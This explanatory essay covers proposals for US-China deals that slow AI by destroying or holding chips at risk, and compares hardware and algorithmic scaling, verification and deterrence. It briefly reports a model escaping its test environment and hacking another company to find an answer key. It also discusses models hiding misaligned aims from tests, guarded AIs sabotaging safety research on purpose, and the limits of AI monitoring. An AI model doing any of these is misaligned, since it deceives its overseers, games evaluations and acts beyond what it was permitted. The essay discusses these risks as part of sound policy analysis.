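# Chip-destruction deals and the choice between compute and algorithms in slowing AI

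## What a slowdown deal is for, and the two ways AI gets better

A chip-destruction deal is an agreement between rival governments to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI), backed by the destruction of the specialised computer chips that AI runs on. The governments may destroy chips at the outset or put them where a rival can destroy them if the agreement fails. No government has signed such a deal. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a detailed proposal for one between the United States and China, titled *AI 2040: Plan A*.

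A deal of this sort can let AI keep improving. Plan A lets it improve slowly for about a decade. That improvement could come from more chips or from better methods of using existing chips, and Plan A chooses more chips. Some other people who want a slowdown would choose better methods, because a large stock of chips is dangerous if the deal collapses.

### Compute and algorithms

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by giving it examples or tasks and adjusting the weights a little each time to improve its output. For a large model, this takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which many chips carry out together in data centres. Compute means this calculation, measured either in operations or in the chips available to do it. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model without repeating the training,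 which is why companies guard them.

Developers can make the next model more capable by using more compute to train it or by finding better algorithms, which yield more capability from the same compute. In this debate, "algorithms" covers new model designs, training recipes and data. Researchers combine compute and algorithms into one measure, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company that ends up with ten times as many chips and algorithms three times as efficient has 10 × 3 = 30 times the effective compute it started with. With its old algorithms, it would have needed about thirty times its original number of chips to train the same model.

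The same factor of 30 could come from thirty times the chips with unchanged algorithms, or from algorithms thirty times as efficient on the old chips. Hardware scaling means raising capability mainly by adding chips while holding algorithms back. Under software scaling, governments freeze the stock of chips and let the algorithms improve. Both can produce the same increase in effective compute, but progress from hardware scaling is much easier for a government to undo later. Chips are bulky, draw a lot of power and come from a few factories. Inspectors can count them, and a missile can destroy them. Algorithms are information, so nobody can take them back once enough people know them.

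The multiplication is a simplification. Some algorithmic improvements work only on very large numbers of chips, so a threefold gain in a giant data centre may be much smaller on a few hundred chips. Researchers also need compute to test new algorithms, so having more chips tends to lead to better algorithms unless someone prevents it.

The choice also affects the kind of AI that developers build. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and people or other AI systems can check this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. Models could instead reason in internal patterns of numbers, which researchers call neuralese. These patterns can carry more information per step than words, but people cannot read them. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought in July 2026, Tom Davidson grants that compute is probably the safer route in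 this respect, since with enough chips developers can run massive models with readable reasoning instead of smaller ones that use neuralese. Davidson still leans towards starting with software scaling, out of concern about the effect the extra chips would have if a deal failed.

### Why some people want a slowdown

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Developers cannot write aims directly into the weights, so they train for good behaviour and then watch how the model behaves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, described the weakness of this method in a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A capable model with the wrong aims might understand its position and hide those aims until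 it no longer needed to, so tests would miss the worst errors. The interview also covered a case in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key. That was a real loss of control, but over a narrow task, and it is not evidence that the model was hiding long-term aims.

People who worry about this problem consider it urgent because AI can do AI research. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would find better algorithms, which would produce more capable AI researchers, which would find the next improvements sooner. This loop can continue without new chips, although the amount of compute affects its speed. It would lead to superintelligence, which Kokotajlo defined in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare as AI that is better than the best humans at everything and also faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo's median estimate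 for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Thomas Larsen, who led the work on Plan A, has a median estimate of 2030 for superintelligence. Both dates are personal forecasts.

In an interview for Axios' *First look*, Larsen contrasted reaching superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" with reaching it in a single year. Kokotajlo thinks the fast version leaves too little time for alignment. Developers would probably have to stop several times along the way, reassess, and perhaps restart training with a different design. Safer designs may also need more compute, and a company racing at full speed has none to spare. The AI Futures Project's list of dangers starts with loss of control, followed by concentration of power. A company or government that controlled an obedient superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and rivals who saw that coming might go to war to prevent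 it. Mass unemployment and bioterrorism are lower on the list.

Some people doubt that an explosion will happen, because human and AI researchers both need chips for their experiments, and a shortage might keep the loop from running away. Davidson takes this possibility seriously and points out that if scarce compute is what prevents an explosion, a deal that multiplies compute could make one possible.

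Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing in Plan A, also gives reasons not to go too slowly in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Agreements between rivals decay. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades before they lapsed, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. A government may also have hidden some chips before the inspectors came, and a secret project running on them gets closer to dangerous AI every year. As ordinary technology advances, a model that once needed a city-sized data centre might eventually need only a university department's hardware, and inspectors could not find every such machine. Alexander concludes that the parties should get what they want from a deal within a decade or two. On that view, a deal has to allow some progress, and somebody has to decide which kind. Supporters of Plan S, the alternative of halting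 large-scale AI research and development altogether, would rather accept the risks of a long pause.

### Plan A in outline

The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* presents Plan A, a scenario the group recommends rather than predicts. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. Instead, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones (98.5% of them, by the group's estimate) and move them to declared data centres that each side's auditors may inspect. After a temporary halt, companies resume training under monitoring and below a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same rate. The companies publish nearly all their research, including code and algorithms, but keep the weights secret, a policy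 called Total Research Transparency. In the mid-2030s the governments pause again, when AI is roughly as able as the best human experts, and set that AI to work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Superintelligence follows in 2040. Throughout, each side keeps the ability to destroy the other's new chips, an arrangement called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

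Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. These percentages are the authors' judgements, and nobody has a record of similar cases to check them against.

Publishing the research is meant to let outside groups "check the AI company's homework", as Kokotajlo told Axios, and to help companies and countries that have fallen behind catch up, so that no single project gains an overwhelming lead. Keeping the weights secret only partly limits this catching up, because anyone with the full recipe and enough chips can train a similar model from scratch.

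### The question

Publication also changes what research is worth to the companies that pay for it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement on LessWrong, an online forum, observed that published research becomes a public good, which everyone can use regardless of who paid for it, and that markets tend to supply too little of such goods. A company that had to share its discoveries with competitors immediately might cut its research drastically, or switch to research that nobody else could exploit, for instance because the results depended on its own data or hardware. The commenter added that less AI research might be the policy's main benefit.

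One of the scenario's authors agreed, replying that "it's a feature, not a bug, that publishing the algos disincentivizes investment" in research on algorithms, because AI progress should come mostly from added compute and less from algorithms. This preference applies to a reversible deal in which the parties are sure to destroy the chips if the deal breaks down. The author expected some algorithmic progress to continue under Plan A and did not object to it, adding that it is probably impossible to solve alignment without making some as a side effect.

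Suppose a country reaches thirty times its original effective compute through chips alone, and its rival then destroys all the new chips. The country returns to its original effective compute. If the gain had come entirely from algorithms, the country would keep all of it. If it had come from ten times the chips and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the country would keep a threefold gain. Hardware scaling is therefore the reversible kind of progress, but only if someone actually destroys the chips. Otherwise, the parties leave the agreement with thirty times the chips and can race faster than before.

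The remark about alignment is in tension with the welcome for lower investment. Research into how models learn and reason can't be cleanly separated into work that makes them safer and work that makes them more capable, so a rule that reduces funding for the whole field may also reduce the research that alignment needs, unless governments fund that research separately. Investment also might not fall, because a company may still profit from being first with a method that it must later share. And a secret project would get every published method for free, which matters a lot if hidden chips are the main way to cheat.

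### Diplomacy in late 2026

Support for slowing AI development has grown faster inside the industry than among governments. On 12 and 13 September 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for slowing, or "pacing", the development of the most advanced systems. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) attributes the timing to models that increasingly help to build their successors while safety measures keep failing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that independent evaluators work inside the companies, with access to internal models, logs and communications. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for the tools needed to pace automated AI development. But the companies had not agreed on what pacing would involve, such as a limit on capability or on the share of compute that goes to research. President Donald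 Trump indicated that he was not interested, and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Singer expects that Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Later that month President Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. They called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define what counts as an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, said such talks must not "drift toward global governance". In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington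 also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big unresolved disputes. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

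Nothing the two governments announced between September and late November limits how many AI chips either may make, buy or run for itself. The American restrictions apply only to a rival's supply, whereas Plan A would have each country open its chips to the other's auditors. The restrictions may also make a later agreement harder to verify. Bessent noted that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the chips they could still buy, while China tries to build its own industry. Inspectors would then have to cover that industry too.

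Kokotajlo now doubts the order of events in Plan A, where almost nothing important happens until the US and China reach their deal. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that serious domestic regulation would more plausibly come first and would make an agreement with China easier to get. Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and tariffs are among the issues they have yet to settle.

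## How a chip-destruction deal would work

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed the simplest chip-destruction deal, which has a single step. The United States and China would each destroy an agreed fraction of their AI chips when AI reaches an agreed level of capability. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a related post, "Cull the GPUs". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the most common kind of AI chip.

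The proposal addresses a common objection to slowing AI, that neither government could tell whether the other was cheating. Working chips are hard to police because they can serve customers one day and help train a more capable model the next. Inspectors would have to monitor their calculations for as long as the deal lasted, without learning the owner's commercial or military secrets. If the chips are destroyed instead, inspectors need to check only once, by counting them as they go into a shredder, because nobody can use them afterwards.

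Greenblatt thinks a cull is probably worse than a well-run comprehensive deal, under which the same chips could be used for safety research or ordinary economic work. A cull's effect also fades if factories keep producing chips. One doubling of the remaining stock cancels a 50% cut, and a little over three doublings cancel a 90% cut. Because both countries give up the same fraction, a country with ten times as many chips as its rival still has ten times as many afterwards. The trailing country might insist on more equal terms.

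### The counting problem

Inspectors can confirm how many chips a country has destroyed. To know how many it has left, they also need to know how many it had. Suppose a country hides a fraction h of its chips and destroys a fraction f of the ones it declares. The declared chips make up 1 − h of the total, and 1 − f of those survive. All the hidden chips survive too, so the fraction of the original stock that remains is:

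(1 − f)(1 − h) + h

This simplifies to (1 − f) + fh. The other side expects 1 − f to remain, so fh is the unexpected extra.

| Share of declared chips destroyed | Left with none hidden | Left with 1.5% hidden | Left with 5% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50.75% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 11.35% | 14.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.5% | 5.95% |

If a country hides 5% of its chips, it ends up with 5% more than its rival expects after a 50% cut, 45% more after a 90% cut, and almost six times as many after a 99% cut. A rough count of chips is therefore good enough for a shallow cut, but a deep cut needs a very accurate one. The 1.5% column matches the AI Futures Project's estimate of the share of existing chips that the two governments could not trace.

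Greenblatt expects that each side's intelligence agencies could fairly easily estimate the other side's chip stock to within 5%, and considers that accurate enough for a minimal version of the deal. Companies have had little reason to hide chips in anticipation of a treaty, so normal business records should exist.

Investigators would also have few places to look. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that customer records from Nvidia, the largest chip designer, and its Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would show where most chips went. The biggest data centres use as much electricity as power plants produce. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that the US accounted for almost three-quarters of the worldwide compute build-out as of May 2025, and expected the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026.

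China's stock is harder to estimate. US officials thought Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. But estimates of Huawei's output that year from the research firm SemiAnalysis and the news agency Bloomberg differ by 50%. China also owns many Nvidia chips, so the percentage error in its total would be smaller. If Huawei's chips made up a third of China's stock on the lower estimate, the higher one would raise the total by about 17%, which is still well outside Greenblatt's margin. Beijing would similarly have to decide whether to believe production records written by American companies and their suppliers.

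Smuggling makes the national totals less reliable even when the world total is accurate, because the manufacturer's records show a smuggled chip in the wrong country. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from a Washington think tank, concluded that smugglers were probably moving large volumes of AI chips into China, and that existing laws made detailed data hard to collect. According to the news site Forkast, the Trump administration has alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose sale to China is effectively banned, for its operations in Inner Mongolia. This weakens Greenblatt's point about records, because anyone who has bought smuggled chips is already hiding them from American export officials, even if companies are not yet hiding chips from treaty inspectors.

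The count can leave out phones and laptops. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress would be in large data centres owned by big companies. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, at $40,000. A cheat who wired together hundreds of consumer chips instead would find them far less useful than their raw speed suggests, because of communication delays and limited memory.

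That may not last as dangerous training runs need fewer chips. *Is a pause enforceable?*, an introduction to a mid-2026 paper on how governments could find hidden chips, raises the possibility that every such policy has a breakdown point, a training-run size below which it can't be enforced.

### Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

Plan A keeps the chips working and prepares for their destruction. Its arrangement, Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD), covers the chips each country adds after the deal begins.

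The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, Chinese troops could reach the American data centres before the United States could defend them, and American troops could do the same in Canada. Kokotajlo expects that the staff of a data centre about to be captured would destroy the chips themselves. Both countries would then lose their new chips without firing missiles at each other's territory. If the American data centres were instead in northern Virginia, close to Washington, China would have to bomb them, which could easily start a world war.

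The data centres have to be near the rival. If one were farther away, its owner would have a better chance of holding it, so the two armies might fight over it. The rival might also decide that attacking it was not worth the trouble. In the Forethought essay, Davidson suggests that each country should also keep its military well away from its own data centres and from the country that hosts them.

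Plan A adds a lock inside the chips. To keep running, each new American chip would need a regular encrypted "continue" message from China, and each new Chinese chip would need one from the United States. In one possible version, China would hold a secret key, and each American chip would check that a message came from the holder of that key before running for another day.

Locking the chips is faster than sending troops and kills nobody, but it leaves the hardware intact. An owner who had secretly found a way around the lock could keep using them. China would also have to trust a lock inside a chip that an American company designed, and the Americans would have to trust that China's part of the design contained no back door. The United States and Russia never agreed on a chip that both could trust, even for the much simpler job of monitoring nuclear weapons.

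Kokotajlo recommends using both methods, although either might be enough. Some people who discussed the plan with the AI Futures Project thought no president would put American data centres in Mongolia. Others thought politicians would never rely on a technical lock and would prefer something that soldiers could destroy. *5 Plan A scenarios*, a forum post, calls gathering compute in non-party countries useful but questions whether it is plausible, and suggests looking for other places where governments could regulate or verify AI.

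Each country would also keep a reserve of chips in cold storage that MACD does not threaten. Each country's reserve would be close in size to its stock before the deal. Without these reserves, a country could lose nearly all its compute if the deal broke down and end up weaker than if it had never signed. The parties could also use the reserves to favour safer AI after a breakdown, by storing the weights of models whose safer designs need extra compute to run, or large numbers of specialised chips that can run only those models.

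### What would be reversed

Davidson reports that Plan A projects the United States having 35% of world compute in 2040, China 20% and all other countries 45%. Compute in cold storage follows the balance before the deal, when the United States had 80%, China 8% and the others 12%. Destruction would therefore raise the ratio of US to Chinese compute from 1.75 to 10.

The percentages hide the size of the loss. Davidson calculates from the AI Futures Project's projections that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the world had 100 units of compute before the deal, the amounts would be roughly these:

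| | United States | China | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80 | 8 | 12 | 100 |
| In 2040, with the deal in force | 350,000 | 200,000 | 450,000 | 1,000,000 |
| After destruction | 80 | 8 | 12 | 100 |

These figures come from a scenario, and real growth could be very different, but they show how thorough the destruction would have to be. If 1% of the new American chips survived in 2040, the United States would have 3,500 extra units, more than forty times its cold storage. A rival could destroy 99% of the chips and still leave the world with far more compute than before the deal. The surviving chips would also run whatever better algorithms the companies had published by then. The parties would need to destroy the new chip factories as well, or the owners could soon replace the lost chips.

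The same projections make it hard to treat MACD as an arrangement between two countries, because nearly half the world's compute in 2040 would belong to neither the United States nor China. Davidson expects that if Europe caught up with the leaders, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then no longer destroy all of Europe's compute without relying on China.

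The host countries would have demands too. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though they are sovereign states that would bargain over security guarantees and access to the technology. Kokotajlo answers that some other country would volunteer if Canada refused. Mongolia has no AI industry and might want the jobs, a share in the data centres and a way to see what happens inside them. It would also gain the power to seize or destroy the data centres. Kokotajlo expects difficult negotiations over who should have that power, and the deal might fail at that point.

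### Disputes short of destruction

The plan has few procedures for settling disagreements. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let AI systems learn new skills while they work. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators think it should be banned. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and the two bargain and threaten each other until they agree to ban it.

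A critic of the AI Futures Project's proposal doubted that either government would sign a deal with so few rules when any dispute could end with a large part of its economy wrecked. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, has a formal dispute process so that its members don't have to settle every disagreement by comparing strength. The critic also worried that a government might use MACD for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain if both sides lost their chips.

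Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that transparency and MACD would still be better than the present situation. In the podcast interview, he said the heavy losses from destruction were deliberate. He said a government should be willing to use it only against something it fears even more, such as a rival's intelligence explosion, and should handle lesser disputes with tariffs, export controls and other ordinary pressure. This would discourage a government from using MACD over a trade quarrel, but it would do much less to reassure a government whose rival would lose little from the exchange.

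### Checking what the chips are doing

The chips keep running while MACD holds, so MACD needs continuous checking, which a cull avoids. Each government has to confirm that the other is using its declared data centres only as it says, that the other has no undeclared ones, and that the locks still work.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of checking compliance by how much cooperation they need. A government can use some of them, such as satellite surveillance, on its own. Others require site access for inspectors or an agreement about the hardware itself. Compute is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, as the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also notes.

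*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that inspectors could immediately begin checking where chips are by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to ensure that no declared chip leaves. Chips could later report their own location remotely, but neither method reveals what a chip is calculating.

Plan A relies partly on publicity to detect violations. Research data centres would post logs of their activity on a public website as the work happened, so rival companies and foreign governments could inspect them. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, because a company could misbehave for weeks between visits or persuade a small team that dangerous work was harmless. Someone would still have to check that the logs were accurate.

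Engineers are working on a way to do that for models that answer customers. A piece of glass with no electronics would split the light in the optical fibre leaving the data centre and send a copy of every answer to the inspectors' computer inside the building. This computer would send out only a short digital fingerprint of each answer. Later, the inspectors would pick some answers at random, and both sides would repeat the calculations behind them in a sealed room. If the fingerprints matched and the work was within the rules, only a signed verdict would leave the room. The inspectors could examine the model's weights there but not take them away.

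Random checks can give inspectors strong assurance that few answers break the rules. If a fraction p of the answers breaks them, the chance that n random checks find no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 checks with no violations, inspectors can therefore be 95% confident that less than 1% of the answers break the rules. After 10,000 such checks, that limit falls to 0.03%.

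But that 1% becomes a larger amount as the world's compute grows. In Plan A's projection for 2040, it is 10,000 units, or a hundred times the entire stock before the deal. To rule out the same amount of cheating as at the start, inspectors would need about 10,000 times as many clean checks. A computer can do most of this work, but it would have to rule out cheating on a smaller and smaller share of the world's compute as the total grows.

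Training is also harder to check than answering customers' queries. The chips exchange data for long periods before they produce a result, so inspectors might need the whole data centre to repeat part of a run. Newer training methods divide the work among groups of chips that communicate only occasionally, so inspectors might be able to repeat one group's work on its own. The calculation would also have to give exactly the same result each time, or an honest operator could fail the check.

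### Cost and readiness

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. It estimates that, with a serious effort, they could be ready within a few years to verify agreements on the development and use of AI in data centres. They would need to install specialised verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could run tests without exposing each other's secrets. Scott Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one to two years.

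The AI Futures Project estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that each new data centre would cost 0.1 to 1% more. Ten billion dollars is about 1.5% of the $670 billion that the largest American technology companies were due to spend on compute clusters in 2026. If these estimates are roughly right, money is a much smaller obstacle than time and security.

The *Summary* (2026) of verification methods from MIRI, a research institute focused on the dangers of advanced AI, warns that existing chips may not withstand tampering by a well-funded government. It adds that better hardware would not solve every problem, because AI capabilities are advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Inspectors might know exactly which model a company was running and still misjudge how dangerous it was.

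Much of the equipment still has to be built. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that government and industry set up test sites, build a fully verifiable data centre and develop ways for intelligence agencies to monitor compute without the other side's help. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that research on verification systems has begun. It also calls for an independent team to attack them and publish the results, including the failures. The estimates of a year or a few years are for how soon engineers could build a complete system. They are little guide to whether it would stop a determined government until an independent team has tried to defeat it.

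### Sabotage without a treaty

Governments could also threaten each other's AI projects without agreeing to anything. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed such a strategy in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the AI data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival heading for dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project. It might begin by secretly degrading a training run and, if that failed, attack the data centre. The three argued that the major powers were already close to this situation, and that the threat of sabotage would discourage each of them from seeking dominance.

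Both strategies use the threat of damage to prevent a race, but MAIM doesn't need the target's consent, so a government could adopt it immediately. But that government would have to find the rival's dangerous project through its own intelligence work, whereas a party to Plan A would have inspectors, public logs and an agreed list of data centres. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that finding such projects is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also doubts the strategy.

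MAIM's supporters suggest some of the same precautions as Plan A. They want governments to make data centres more transparent, place them far from cities and say clearly how they would escalate. But a state that sabotages one training run leaves the rival with most of its chips, so the rival can try again. MACD removes nearly all the new chips on both sides, including those doing harmless work, and leaves each side with a reserve of known size.

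### The comparison with nuclear treaties

The START treaties show that hostile governments can accept intrusive checks on their most valuable weapons. For two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors watched shipments from a plant in Utah. The last of the treaties, New START, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation over tensions around Ukraine.

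A missile factory's output is easier to judge than a data centre's, since a banned missile has a known size and shape. Surplus warheads also have almost no peaceful use, although engineers can dilute the uranium in some of them into fuel for power stations. Even an old AI chip can do useful civilian work, so a government that destroys its chips also loses the medical research, business software and other services that run on them. That loss is a good reason to prefer MACD to an immediate cull, and it would also make destroying the chips later much more expensive.

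## The case for adding chips and holding algorithms back

The AI Futures Project judges a slowdown by what people accomplish during it. On this view, a ten-year delay can reduce the danger less than a five-year one if nobody uses the extra time to make AI safer. One of Plan A's authors made this argument in an essay defending the plan, and guessed that alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed. No deal is likely to last that long, so AI systems would have to do most of the research.

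### Why a slowdown should allow progress

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that human researchers working alone would probably need more than a decade. A billion AIs that were as capable as human researchers and thought a hundred times as fast might finish in a few years, if they were aligned and not deceiving anyone. At that speed, each AI would do a thousand years of thinking in ten years. Experiments would speed up less, because training a model takes the same time however fast the researcher thinks.

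Safety research also has to be about the right kind of AI. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented in 2017. If governments had paused AI before then to study safety, much of what researchers learned would no longer have applied once transformers arrived. Pausing while AI is still too weak has the same problem, and it may also use up political support and a careful developer's lead over its rivals. Plan A therefore delays its main pause until AI is about as able as the best human experts, and predicts that safety research will then be both fast and relevant.

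Such AIs might do the research badly on purpose. Plan A's main protection is to guard them closely enough that they could do little harm even if misaligned. Astral Codex Ten describes AIs from other companies and countries watching everything the guarded AIs do and reporting anything suspicious to people, while hired attackers keep testing the security. Scott Alexander does not expect these measures to contain a superintelligence. The measures might also fail earlier than hoped. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of Plan A's authors accepted that the pause would then have to come at a lower level of capability, so the AIs would be less help with the research.

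The argument so far supports progress of any kind, since better algorithms could also produce expert-level AI and let more copies of it run on the same chips. The preference for chips rests on two further claims, one about who else benefits from each kind of progress and one about what safety requires.

### Who else benefits

A published algorithm helps everyone who has chips, including secret projects, while a new chip helps only whoever controls it. In one branch of Plan A, China runs a covert project with the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research. The legal research effort therefore has about 200 times as much compute as the secret one.

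If the legal projects then get ten times as many chips, their advantage grows from 200 times to 2,000 times, and the secret project can't train anything it couldn't train before. If they publish algorithms that are ten times as efficient, their advantage stays at 200 times, but the secret project's effective compute grows tenfold. A reader of the AI Futures Project asked why China's covert project would need more than ten years to make the progress that the leading companies could have made in about one. One of the scenario's authors replied that the covert project would have far less compute, and that limiting the leakage of algorithms is one of the main reasons for relying on chips.

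The argument assumes that a secret project can't easily find more chips. So far, ordinary devices are a poor substitute. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful training run spread across separate locations was only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that a cheat would have to link 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model, which nobody could do secretly.

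Governments could instead try to keep new algorithms secret, but researchers can memorise an idea and take it home. To prevent that, the two governments would have to confine researchers and auditors to the data centres for long periods and cut off nearly all their communication. Outsiders could not check whether the work was safe, and governments would have to trust a small group they could barely talk to. The AI Futures Project considers bad regulation a bigger danger than secret projects, so it prefers publication. To guard against leaks, it relies mainly on having companies develop fewer new algorithms. Publishing every algorithm would be much riskier if companies were discovering them as fast as they could.

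### Paying for safety

A safety tax is the extra compute or lost performance that developers accept for a safer design. Kokotajlo compared it to the price of seat belts and airbags, since nobody can build a safe car without spending anything on safety. If a safer training method needs three times as much compute, it takes three times as long on the same chips, and a company in a close race would fall behind.

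The AI Futures Project's main example is readable reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that reasons in words needs ten times as much compute as a neuralese model to reach the same ability, though nobody knows the true ratio. During a race, a company that keeps its model reasoning in words must either accept a less capable model than its rivals have or buy ten times as many chips. Under a deal, governments can ban neuralese for everyone, so no company falls behind its rivals by complying.

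Under the ban, developers still need ten times as much compute to get the same results. If the stock of chips grows a hundredfold, they can meet that need and still have ten times as much compute left for further progress. If the stock is frozen, they have to accept weaker models until somebody finds algorithms that are ten times as efficient, and those algorithms would then spread. Models with readable reasoning also need the extra compute whenever they run, so a large workforce of AI researchers built on them would need many more chips than one that used neuralese.

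Davidson calls this advantage "a big deal" in the Forethought essay, but points out that people will eventually have to learn to align neuralese systems unless they ban them forever. The extra chips would let developers postpone that problem until they have more capable AI to help with it.

The argument applies to any safety measure that requires extra compute, such as having several AIs check each answer or stopping a training run and restarting it with a different design, but not to a safety problem that nobody knows how to solve with any amount of compute.

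### Steering research

Plan A's rules apply mainly to what companies do in large data centres. Researchers may think about any idea and must publish what they find, but a company needs permission to use a dangerous new method in a large training run. Each government regulates its own companies, and the two negotiate when they disagree, as in the dispute over continual learning. As they raise the capability ceiling, the governments try to get most of the improvement from larger training runs.

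Some algorithmic progress would continue, and regulators would try to push it towards kinds that are hard to copy. A new model design can fit in a short paper, but a large library of training environments (automatically graded tasks on which a model practises) is far too large for a researcher to memorise. Companies could also design software and chips together, so that the software runs poorly on anyone else's hardware. Methods that work only at very large scale would be of little use to a secret project with a few hundred thousand chips.

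Publication is also supposed to make companies less keen to look for new algorithms, but it can't be the main cause of the slowdown. According to a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the authors conceded this on a podcast, saying that the "load-bearing part" has to come from regulation.

Another commenter doubted that regulators could hold algorithms back. In the commenter's example, an Indian company publishes a paper about training data that make its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the data also made the AI more intelligent, although standard tests don't show it, and that the paper omits important details. The American regulator has only 200 staff and is also handling complaints about bias, persuasion and the effect of an ocean data centre on fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, several other companies have probably copied the method. The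 commenter expects such rules to slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) raises a further, technical difficulty, arguing that adding chips makes new algorithms easier to find. Its evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design for language models. To match a small transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations, an LSTM needed about six times as much compute. At 10¹⁷ operations it needed 28 times as much, and extrapolating to the scale of the first transformers in 2017 gives about 91 times.

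A researcher working with very little compute might overlook a sixfold gain or attribute it to careful tuning, but nobody would overlook a hundredfold gain. Plan A would raise the largest training runs from about 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035, a millionfold increase. Forethought expects this growth to make methods that benefit from scale more obvious, and to reveal new ones that nobody could have noticed in smaller runs. The evidence is strongest for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It is much weaker for the later stages, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards, though Forethought suspects scale matters there too.

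This objection is serious, but it doesn't defeat the plan. Regulators can ban a method from large training runs even after everyone has noticed it, and a method that needs enormous scale is of little use to a small secret project. But regulators would have more to ban, and more pressure to resist, than if the methods had stayed undiscovered. The banned methods would also be public, so a government that broke the deal could start using them at once. They would add to the "dry tinder", the chips and unused algorithms that could make a resumed race faster.

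### How much would leak

The essay defending Plan A estimates how much AI progress would reach covert projects under Total Research Transparency and two more secretive policies. Under "filtered transparency", researchers work inside a guarded area and outsiders see only edited reports, but the researchers can still go home and take ideas with them. Under "algorithmic security", the researchers stay inside the guarded area.

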